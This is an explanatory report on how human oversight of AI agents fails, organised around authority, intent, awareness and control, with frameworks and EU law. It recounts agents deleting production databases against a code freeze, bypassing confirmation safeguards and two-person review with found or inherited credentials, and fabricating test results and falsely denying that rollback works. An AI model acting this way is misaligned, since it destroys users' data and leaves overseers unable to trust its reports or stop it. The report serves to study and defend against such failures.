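# How human oversight of autonomous agents fails: authorisation, intent, awareness and control

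## What is human oversight of an autonomous agent, and in what ways can it fail?

An AI agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings and takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person choosing each one. Some agents write and run software; others answer customers, book travel or move money. Human oversight means that people watch an agent while it works, or check what it did, and step in when something goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the EU AI Act, the main US risk management framework for AI and the OECD's AI principles all rely on human oversight. They also found that regulators and researchers use the word "oversight" loosely, often as a synonym for control.

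### How an agent acts, and who stands around it

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that reads and produces text. On its own, the model cannot delete a file or send an email. Ordinary software around the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a request in a set format that names the tool and fills in its inputs. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

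Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model requests the server's log and receives it as text. It then requests a database query, reads the result, and requests a command that changes a setting. The model keeps making tool calls and using their results to choose the next step until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or steps. The calls that read the log and change the setting work in much the same way, but only the second alters anything. The last chance to stop that change without having anything to undo is after the model requests the command and before the command runs.

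The cycle resembles an older one from military strategy, John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, and Manheim and Homewood note that this step holds nearly all the complexity in Boyd's version, although schemes that rank systems by "level of autonomy" mostly leave it out. An agent fails at orienting when, for example, it reads a database correctly but mistakes it for a test copy.

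The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The overseer is the person responsible for watching the agent and intervening. A freelance programmer using a coding agent is both. In a large company, an employee may give the agent a task while an operations team watches the logs, and the employee may not know how to reach that team. The agent's authority is what the principal has allowed it to do. Its technical access is what its credentials and tools make possible, and this is usually wider than its authority, just as a cleaner's master key opens rooms the cleaner isn't supposed to enter.

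The overseer learns about the agent's actions through an information path, such as a log, an alert or the agent's own summary. The overseer can then carry out decisions through an intervention path, for instance by pressing a stop button, revoking a password or restoring a backup.

People can approve each of an agent's steps, supervise the agent while it runs, or review its work afterwards. With step-by-step approval, the agent halts at an approval checkpoint and waits for consent before it acts. This catches a bad action before it has any effect, but it interrupts the overseer constantly, since an agent that makes three hundred tool calls in an afternoon would ask three hundred times. An overseer who supervises a running agent has to notice trouble and interrupt within the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented.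 An overseer who reviews afterwards can only repair the damage and change the next run. In practice, supervision during the run is often missing. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, observe that practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and letting the agent report once the whole task is finished.

Manheim and Homewood would divide these arrangements differently. They use "control" only for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation, "oversight" for later review and for governance, and "supervision" for the two together. "Oversight" here covers all three arrangements, as it does in most of the literature on agents. Under either definition, they argue, oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs a means of control. An alert about odd behaviour cannot prevent harm if the person who receives it has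 no way to act on it.

They are also sceptical of the phrase "human in the loop". Some organisations put a person into an automated process merely to approve a result that the system has already computed, and the person's judgement changes nothing. Readers can therefore learn little from the phrase about how much oversight takes place. The system's boundaries also depend partly on how someone chooses to describe it. In their example, a manager can describe the same factory line, with its human quality inspector, either as an automated process under outside review or as one system that includes a human.

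### Four questions about an action

Oversight of any single action by an agent can fail in four ways. The action is unauthorised if the agent did not have the authority to take it, and unintended if the principal did not want it. There is an awareness failure if the overseer did not know about the action or understand it in time to act. If no one could stop or reverse the action, this report calls the failure a loss of control.

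In a well-documented case from July 2025, the answer to all four questions was no, though the last answer needs a qualification. Replit sells a coding agent that writes software from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out and blogged about the experience on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that he still seemed positive about it at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database.

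The agent had no authority to make the deletion. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The agent could still make the deletion because it had technical access. Nobody wanted the deletion either. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible, in posts that LatestLY reproduced.

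Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. His information about the project was also unreliable, because much of it came from the agent, which had produced fabricated test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page. The freeze Lemkin had set did not stop the deletion. It was an instruction in the same channel as every other instruction. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others, whereas a real boundary is one it cannot cross.

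The fourth "no", on reversal, needs qualification. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He seems to have believed it, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent was wrong. Lemkin later posted that the rollback did work, though Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and the AI Incident Database still lists significant data loss. By Lemkin's account, then, he had a working way to intervene and did not know it. For a while, a failure of awareness looked like a loss of control, and the agent's false statement delayed the recovery.

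The fixes Masad announced address different questions. Automatically separating development and production databases reduces technical access, so a coding agent's mistake no longer reaches live data. A "planning-only" mode lets the user discuss the work while the agent is unable to change anything. Improvements to the rollback system concern whether changes can be undone. None of these fixes would make an agent better at understanding what "freeze" means.

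The four failures can occur separately, as the invented cases in this table show, but they look like one in the Replit case because they all happened at once. The last column is based on whether a person who knew about the action would have had the means and the time to stop or undo it.

| Invented case | Authority? | Wanted? | Known in time? | Stoppable or reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorised but unintended.** A shop owner lets an agent delete duplicate customer records. It takes a father and son with the same name and address for one person and deletes the son. The owner sees this in the log that evening and restores him. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
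| **Unauthorised but wanted.** An agent may draft letters but not send them. It sends a payment reminder to a late client. The manager sees it in the outbox, where she has ten minutes to recall it, and is pleased to let it go. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Unnoticed but stoppable.** An agent with authority to book hotels picks Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a meeting in Cambridge, England. Cancellation is free for two days. The confirmation goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
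| **Noticed but unstoppable.** An agent starts sending an approved newsletter with a wrong price in it. The overseer sees the first copies go out. Only an administrator can suspend the mail account, and he is on a train. | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Each case calls for a different remedy. Tighter permissions would not have helped the shop owner, because the agent stayed within the permissions it had. The traveller never knew there was something to stop, so a better stop button would have made no difference. The agent that sent the payment reminder exceeded a limit the manager had set, though this failure is the easiest to dismiss because nothing bad came of it. Her satisfaction with the result makes her less likely to find out why it happened, and the agent may next send a letter she would never have sent.

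The questions can also be answered at different times. If someone has written down what the agent is allowed to do, an overseer can tell whether it had authority as soon as it acts. The principal may not know whether they wanted the result until they see it. The answers about awareness and control depend less on the agent than on the people and equipment around it, so the same action by the same agent can be harmless in one office and disastrous in another.

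### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control has by far the most varied definitions of the four failures. Some writers use the phrase for human extinction and others for an agent that ignores an instruction. The definitions differ mainly in how bad the situation must be for the term to apply, and in what people have lost.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, treats loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording sets no threshold of harm, but the chapter is about systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the Union market and be capable of spreading at scale.

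The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a much higher bar for loss of control, which it defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required only "no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The 2026 edition expressly distinguishes such scenarios from present-day systems that behave in unintended ways. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it confines the term to catastrophic and existential cases that need their own kind of emergency response.

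The same literature distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because they have come to rely on the system for decisions they used to make. The International AI Safety Report covers active loss in its chapter on loss of control and passive loss mostly in other chapters, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition. The distinction does not fit single agents well. Lemkin's agent broke an instruction, but no one has established that it was trying to escape his control, and Lemkin had not stopped paying attention.

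Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes someone who wants the sun to rise, because it will rise anyway, and someone who wins the lottery, because the win was luck.

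On this account, loss of control means that people lose control over their own aims, whether or not a machine gains any. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control, although no AI system has taken it over. Control also depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. In the Replit case, Lemkin lost control of a low-level goal, keeping the database unchanged during the freeze, but his higher-level goal of having a working business survived once the data were restored. The definition is broad enough to cover much that has nothing to do with agents. Chin and colleagues openly accept this, saying that by their definition the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time.

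Safety engineers use "control" in their own sense. In the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, a system is under control as long as it stays within its safety constraints, and control is lost when it leaves them, even if every component worked as designed. An unauthorised action or an awareness failure could then cause a loss of control, whereas the four questions list both alongside loss of control.

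The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers control lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which is the closest match to the sense used here. This definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on how OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while under evaluation that summer.

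In this report, loss of control means that a person who wants to stop or redirect an agent, or reverse what it has done, cannot do so. The agent need not resist, the harm need not be large, and the loss of control may last nine seconds or be permanent. The EU and UN wordings leave out reversal, but this report includes it because someone who discovers a deletion afterwards has no other form of control left. Lemkin's failed freeze counts as loss of control here, though it would fall far short of the International AI Safety Report's definition.

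### What the incident record can support

Single cases like Replit's show that a failure is possible. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have made the broadest attempt so far to compare many such cases. Later sections draw on their study for particular failures, so it matters how the study was constructed.

They started from two public collections of AI incidents documented in the news, the AIAAIC repository with 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database with 1,505, as of 17 June 2026. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, an existing "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then checked each record against its news sources and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, because no failure had actually occurred, or because the failure did not arise between an agent and the people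 using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

To see what the search had missed, they screened a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three quarters of those in the two collections. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some reassurance about the categories but doesn't make the totals more reliable.

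Two of the researchers derived those categories from the incidents themselves, starting with a random sample of 200 and revising over more than sixteen rounds. They arrived at 12 "failure modes" in three groups, based on whether the breakdown came during the interaction, in the handling of an error, or over prolonged use. When two people independently coded the same 139 incidents, their agreement on the modes, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. An incident can show several modes, and the average is about 1.6 per incident.

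The modes do not correspond exactly to the four questions. Several concern what users can see and several concern what they can stop or undo, but "boundary violation" covers both an agent that goes beyond what the user allowed and one that does more than the user asked. This category combines authority and intent, so a reader who wants to separate them has to go back to the individual cases.

The researchers also coded each incident by autonomy, putting 453 in a low band and 242 in a high one. In the low band, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes. One example is a journalist who could not get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to stop telling him it loved him, though he could close the window at any time. In the high band, the system leads while the user delegates, approves or observes, as Lemkin did. Many low-autonomy incidents therefore involve chatbots that would hardly count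 as agents by the definition at the start of this section; Wang and colleagues include them as a baseline. The high band includes both users who approve a plan before anything happens and users who see only a summary at the end, even though their chances of preventing harm are very different.

All 12 modes appeared in both bands. The researchers conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more than its kind, and that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. The cases support the second conclusion well. The first is weaker, as the researchers partly concede, because they derived the categories from a collection in which low-autonomy incidents outnumber the others almost two to one, so categories that fit both bands were likely to emerge. The high-autonomy incidents also fall mostly in the later years of a record running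 from 2016 to 2026, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

None of the counts measures how often agents fail in use, because the repositories don't record how many tasks people gave to agents. A product with ten reported incidents in a million tasks has twice as many incidents as one with five in ten thousand, but a fiftieth of the failure rate. The larger number of low-autonomy incidents is therefore not evidence that close involvement is riskier than delegation, since for most of the decade there was little delegation to report on.

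The numerator is also distorted, because an incident enters these collections when somebody notices it, makes it public and attracts coverage. Wang and colleagues expect this to favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. Companies seldom publish what they catch internally. Awareness failures are affected most, because an action that nobody notices cannot be reported. The Replit deletion reached both repositories through Lemkin's own posts.

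## What must a person know and be able to do to oversee an agent?

Awareness failures and losses of control depend partly on what the overseer knows and can do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do this reliably. Later research on oversight has built on these conditions.

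### The four conditions

An overseer has causal power if they can make enough of a difference to the system or its effects, and above all to the risk. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions committee that gets recommendations from an AI tool may only need to be free to ignore them.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. They can be unsure or even ignorant about some of this, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.

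People have self-control in this sense if they can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. Lack of sleep or tedium can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. They still count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as self-controlled, because they regard the reflex as a real decision made in a split second.

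Finally, overseers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who supervises an admissions system may have power, knowledge and self-control, but is a bad overseer if they use these to override the system's high rankings of applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of role also do damage, as when a freelance programmer who supervises their own coding agent also wants the job finished by five o'clock. Designers can't screen out bad motives, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges, but they can make the job satisfying so that overseers are more likely to want to do it well.

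A stop button that does nothing fails the condition of causal power. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the person influence. Lemkin's code freeze in the Replit case was a pseudo-option, since the agent could still delete the database however often he declared the freeze. An expensive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.

A working button that nobody knows when to press fails the epistemic access condition instead. Lemkin was also in this position after the deletion, when he had a working rollback but believed he didn't.

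### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues make a strong claim: a person is effective in oversight if and only if they meet all four conditions.

The four conditions seem necessary for an oversight arrangement as a whole, though not for each person in it. Suppose a night operator sees the alerts but only a database administrator can revoke the agent's password. Neither of them meets all four conditions, yet together they can stop the agent if the operator can reach the administrator by phone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) allows for oversight spread over several people and organisations, and counts coordination among the things such oversight needs. Accidental prevention is a weaker objection to the conditions. A cleaner who doesn't know an agent exists might trip over a power cable and shut it down just before it deletes something,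 but the conditions are meant for reducing risk reliably, which such accidents don't do.

The claim that these conditions are sufficient is harder to test, because their definitions already contain the word "sufficient". If an overseer had knowledge, power, self-control and good intentions and the harm still happened, a defender of the claim could always reply that the knowledge or the power must have been insufficient. This makes the claim hard to refute, but of limited help to someone who wants to know in advance how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional. They hold that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the level required depends on the setting, but they do not specify that level.

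Two further limits apply even if one accepts the definitions. First, an overseer can meet all four conditions and harm can still occur. She may correctly judge that an action has a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong, decide that the benefit is worth the risk, and be unlucky. Second, the conditions have to hold for the overseer's whole workload. If an agent makes three hundred tool calls in an afternoon, she might meet all four conditions for any one of them without coming close to meeting them for all three hundred.

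On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An overseer who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm is therefore not to blame for it, though an employer may still blame them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. People seem to sense when they lack this power or knowledge. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one.

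Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight and objected that people often can't do what such policies ask of them. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, people miss errors because they rely on the machine too much, or override correct outputs because they trust it too little, and remedies such as training or confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. Green would require institutions to show that people can oversee a given system before anyone relies on that oversight. Other critics find it ironic that organisations often buy these systems to improve on human judgement and then appoint humans to supervise them.

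Sterz and colleagues reply that operators have caught machine errors in documented cases, and that better design can help. In their example, a machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead with it; otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this gave better decisions than letting the person choose freely. Sterz and colleagues add that dismissing oversight is premature until someone has settled what would make it effective.

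The reply shows that people can meet the conditions under some designs, but not that they usually do. Its example also transfers poorly to agents, which choose from an open-ended range of commands rather than a fixed list of labels with one right answer. The reply therefore doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. The conditions are useful to his argument too, because they specify what that evidence would have to be about.

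### How the conditions combine

An overseer uses these abilities in sequence. They must receive information about a harmful action, understand it and act on it, and the intervention must work. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly argues that the powers to review and to intervene are inseparable.

Gaube and colleagues break the sequence down further. Successful monitoring has three preconditions: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. Successful intervention depends on "oversight capability" and "intervention feasibility". Oversight capability is whether the person is able to act, including their permissions, skills, willingness and coordination with others. Intervention feasibility is whether an intervention exists that addresses the risk in the circumstances,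 and at what effort and cost. An overseer with full administrator rights can be capable but have no feasible intervention, for instance because the email has already been sent.

The table uses invented figures for an agent that attempts 1,000 harmful actions. Each probability is the chance that one link holds if all the earlier links have held.

| Link | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues | Main condition in Sterz and colleagues | Probability | Actions still on course to be prevented |
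|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information arrives | Availability | Epistemic access | 0.9 | 900 |
| Overseer understands it | Detection and interpretation | Epistemic access, self-control | 0.8 | 720 |
| Overseer acts on it | Capability | Self-control, fitting intentions | 0.9 | 648 |
| The stop works | Feasibility | Causal power | 0.9 | 583 |

The overseer prevents about 58% of the harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), although none of the four figures looks alarming on its own. The calculation doesn't depend on the match between the two frameworks, which is rough. For example, Gaube and colleagues treat a missing permission as a matter of capability, while Sterz and colleagues treat it as a matter of causal power.

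The product cannot exceed the probability of the weakest link. With a perfect stop button, the overseer would prevent 65% of the harmful actions. Raising understanding from 0.8 to 0.9 instead would prevent 66%. To prevent 95%, each of the four links would have to hold about 98.7% of the time.

A second overseer helps less than one might expect, because colleagues usually read the same log and press the same button. A gap in the log or a broken button therefore stops both of them. If the two failed independently at every link, at least one would succeed in 83% of cases. If they share the log and the button, and only understanding and action are independent, the figure drops to 75%. Even that requires that neither leaves the job to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified the risk of such a diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers when they tried out their framework on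 a hiring system.

Real values for these probabilities would have to be measured. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and recovery, rather than merely checking that an approval button exists. It also points out that the same person sees different things at different stages, so a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command.

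### Time, and the PocketOS deletion

All four links can hold and the overseer can still be too late. For an intervention to prevent harm,

**time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time to irreversible effect**

where every clock starts at the first sign of the problem. The right-hand side is the intervention window. Delays in the information path count towards the time to notice, so a log that updates every five minutes can use up the whole window by itself.

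An overseer may have only seconds to stop an agent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates to 24 April 2026, caused a 30-hour outage.

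Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. On the user's machine, it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, that happened to give access to everything in the account. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request.

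An overseer watching the screen at that moment might notice the request after three seconds. She would then have to work out what it meant, but the command identified the storage volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not show that a business was running on it. Working that out in ten seconds would be quick. If the stop took another two, she would need fifteen seconds in total, and the window was nine.

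Nine seconds overstates the time the overseer had to intervene, because Railway's system carried out such requests immediately. Once the agent had sent this one, stopping the agent would not have cancelled it, and she would have needed a way to stop Railway's system. She might have had more time if she had noticed the agent using a token from an unrelated file for a routine fix, and had recognised that this was odd.

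With an approval checkpoint before execution, the agent requests the deletion and then waits, so the nine seconds don't begin until someone consents. If the overseer takes a minute to notice the request and ten minutes to think about it, the time available grows by the same eleven minutes. A refusal takes effect at once because there is nothing to halt. The timing condition therefore holds however slow the person is, as long as silence counts as a refusal. If the agent may proceed after thirty seconds without an answer, the overseer again has limited time to stop the deletion.

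Making the agent wait for an answer does not help the overseer understand the request. Someone who sees "3d2c42fb" and clicks "approve" still loses the database. If every request reached the overseer and every refusal stopped the action, but the rates of understanding and acting stayed the same as before, the overseer would prevent 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of harmful actions. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the action is now also blocked when a hesitant overseer gives no answer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore calls for a checkpoint where the risk is high, an independent basis for the person's judgement, and a decision that actually stops the action.

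The checkpoint also has to be in the interface the agent uses. Railway's dashboard already asked users to confirm that they wanted to delete a project, then delayed the deletion by 48 hours and offered an undo button. Abdelwahab writes that the agent bypassed these protections by sending its request directly to an older interface meant for programs, which lacked them.

On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended its 48-hour delay before deletions become final to those made through the programming interface. PocketOS's founder says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was too late to stop a nine-second deletion but would have been well within the 48 hours. The incident happened on Friday 24 April, and even with the delay, a deletion that Friday evening would have been final if nobody had noticed it until Monday morning. The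 delay also doesn't prevent an outage, so customers lose the service long before the company permanently loses the data.

PocketOS eventually got its data back. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that the customer recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. The older interface had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Someone at Railway could therefore reverse the deletion even though nobody at PocketOS could. Causal power over an agent's effects can lie with a company that has never heard of the agent, and the most useful thing for the overseer to know may then be whom to contact there.

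### Deciding before the agent acts

People can't approve everything an agent does or keep up with one that acts in seconds. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, conclude that oversight which reacts to an agent's actions reaches a structural limit. Intervening on single actions destroys the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while looking for patterns across many actions may reveal the harm only once it is complete. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the four conditions.

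They propose that the principal do more of the work in advance by writing a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the circumstances in which the agent must hand a decision to a person. The agent acts within the agenda, and the principal then inspects the record and revises the agenda for the next run. In their running example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't review each reply, but she can specify beforehand which kinds of correspondence are confidential and which she must see.

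The engineer Thomas Sheridan had earlier divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues in effect shift effort from monitoring to the activities before and after it. They present this as a complement to intervention during the run, and the agenda's rules can trigger such intervention.

Under the four conditions, the proposal requires less speed from the principal but more foresight. The principal must know which situations will matter before they arise, and PocketOS had no obvious reason to foresee that a routine task would end in a deletion. The principal also still needs causal power, which now depends on the agent following the agenda. Lemkin's freeze was a rule of this kind, and nothing enforced it. Baum and colleagues recognise such failures of compliance, along with failures to specify the agenda, translate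 it for the machine and inspect the results. For actions that no one can undo, a limit outside the agent seems essential.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law contains its own list of what an overseer needs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under its fourth paragraph, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

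- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) disregard, override or reverse the output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues match (a) and (c) to epistemic access, (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, and (b) to epistemic access and self-control. The list has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, although the Act's fines give companies a reason to want the right things. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list mentions a system's output but not its input. This gap matters for agents because an agent's next step depends on what it has just read, and an overseer who sees only the step may not be able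 to tell that the agent misread something.

The list also gives providers no timing condition to design for. A stop button that takes twelve seconds to work still counts as a stop button under point (e), but it would have been useless to PocketOS. A court might nonetheless find the oversight inadequate, since Article 14 requires it to be effective. *AI Agents Under EU Law* goes some way towards supplying a timing condition. For irreversible actions, it calls for confirmation prompts beforehand, undo functions where technically possible, and limits on automation that the user can adjust. It also suggests software that traces which of the agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting consent and lets the others continue.

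None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies had worried about the original date because the technical standards and guidelines were not ready.

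Even then, many agents may fall outside Article 14. Its duties depend on a system's intended use, and the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education and the administration of justice. A coding agent at a company like PocketOS would not obviously qualify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports, however, that under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

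Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 fits agents badly. They consider its fourth paragraph naive for assuming that an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt the agent or reverse what it did. The PocketOS case supports them on supervision during a run. It is less damaging to Article 14 as a whole, whose general demand for effective oversight also allows checkpoints and delayed deletions. Baum and colleagues argue that their anticipatory approach is compatible with the article too.

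The law may be weaker on who has to act. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, and suspend it when certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. A provider could build an agent that waits for consent before every deletion, and a deployer that found the prompts annoying could turn them off without clearly breaking the law.

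## How do agents come to act without authorisation?

PocketOS lost its database because an agent found a token that could do far more than the task required. Unauthorised actions usually start from a gap of this kind between technical access and authority. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, define the gap as a set of unsafe actions:

**unsafe actions = actions the agent can carry out, minus actions the principal has authorised**

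Suppose an agent can read, edit and delete customer records, but its principal has authorised it only to read and edit them. Deletion is then the only unauthorised action it can take. The number of such actions grows if the agent finds a password, which extends its access, or if the principal announces a freeze, which withdraws authority but not access. If there are no such actions, the agent cannot act without authorisation, however badly it reasons.

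In practice, it is hard to compare what an agent's credentials permit with what its principal has authorised. An administrator can look up or test what a credential permits, but the authorisation may exist only as a sentence in a chat, a company policy or an unstated assumption. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) warns against inferring authority from access, because an agent may be able to reach a system, or hold a working password, without having permission to use either.

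### Access that is too broad, borrowed or out of date

The PocketOS token was meant for managing web domains, according to Wang and colleagues. It had allowed more than that since its creation, long before the agent found it.

An agent can also inherit access from the person it works for. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was working on a bug at AWS, the company's cloud division, with an engineer's elevated permissions. Wang and colleagues write that AWS normally required two people to sign off on changes to production systems, but the inherited permissions let Kiro bypass this. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder.

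Amazon denies that AI was to blame for the outage. It attributes the outage to "user error", a role with misconfigured permissions, and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts conflict less than they seem to. A misconfigured role gives its user access they have no authority to use, and Amazon is right that this can happen without any AI. But the extra access did no harm until it was used, and according to the Financial Times, Kiro chose deletion. Nobody can say whether an engineer fixing the same bug by hand would also have chosen it.

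It is less clear what the agent bypassed. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added after the outage, so the two-person rule may not have applied firmly to this role before. If no software enforced the rule there, the agent had nothing to bypass. Either way, the case exposes a weakness in two-person rules. They are meant to make a second person think about a change, and they assume that a first person has already done so. When an agent acts through an engineer's account, the engineer may never have considered the change.

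An agent can also keep its access to data after the owner withdraws permission. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Microsoft's Copilot went on returning saved copies of code from more than 20,000 once-public collections on GitHub after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Those changes did not affect copies stored elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues classify both the Kiro and the Copilot case as overextension of delegated authority, in which permission given for one purpose spreads to others. They found it in 44 of their 695 incidents, 28 at high autonomy (about 12% of high-autonomy incidents) and 16 at low autonomy (about 4% of low-autonomy ones). These counts don't show how often agents fail in use. At low autonomy the agent mostly disclosed something it shouldn't have, whereas at high autonomy it took actions. The collection also includes unauthorised actions outside these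 44. Wang and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example of a different category, insufficient control, and some of the 261 boundary violations will be unauthorised as well.

### Acting on the wrong person's instructions

An agent with exactly the right permissions can still use them for the wrong person. Computer scientists call a program that does this a confused deputy. It holds authority from several sources and can't determine which one applies to a given request. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of the same failure in agent software.

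*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) offers a precise test. Let R be the list of all permitted pairs of someone and something they may access. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when

**(user, resource) is not in R, but (agent, resource) is in R.**

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee has no right to see the personnel database, but the agent has access to it for administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

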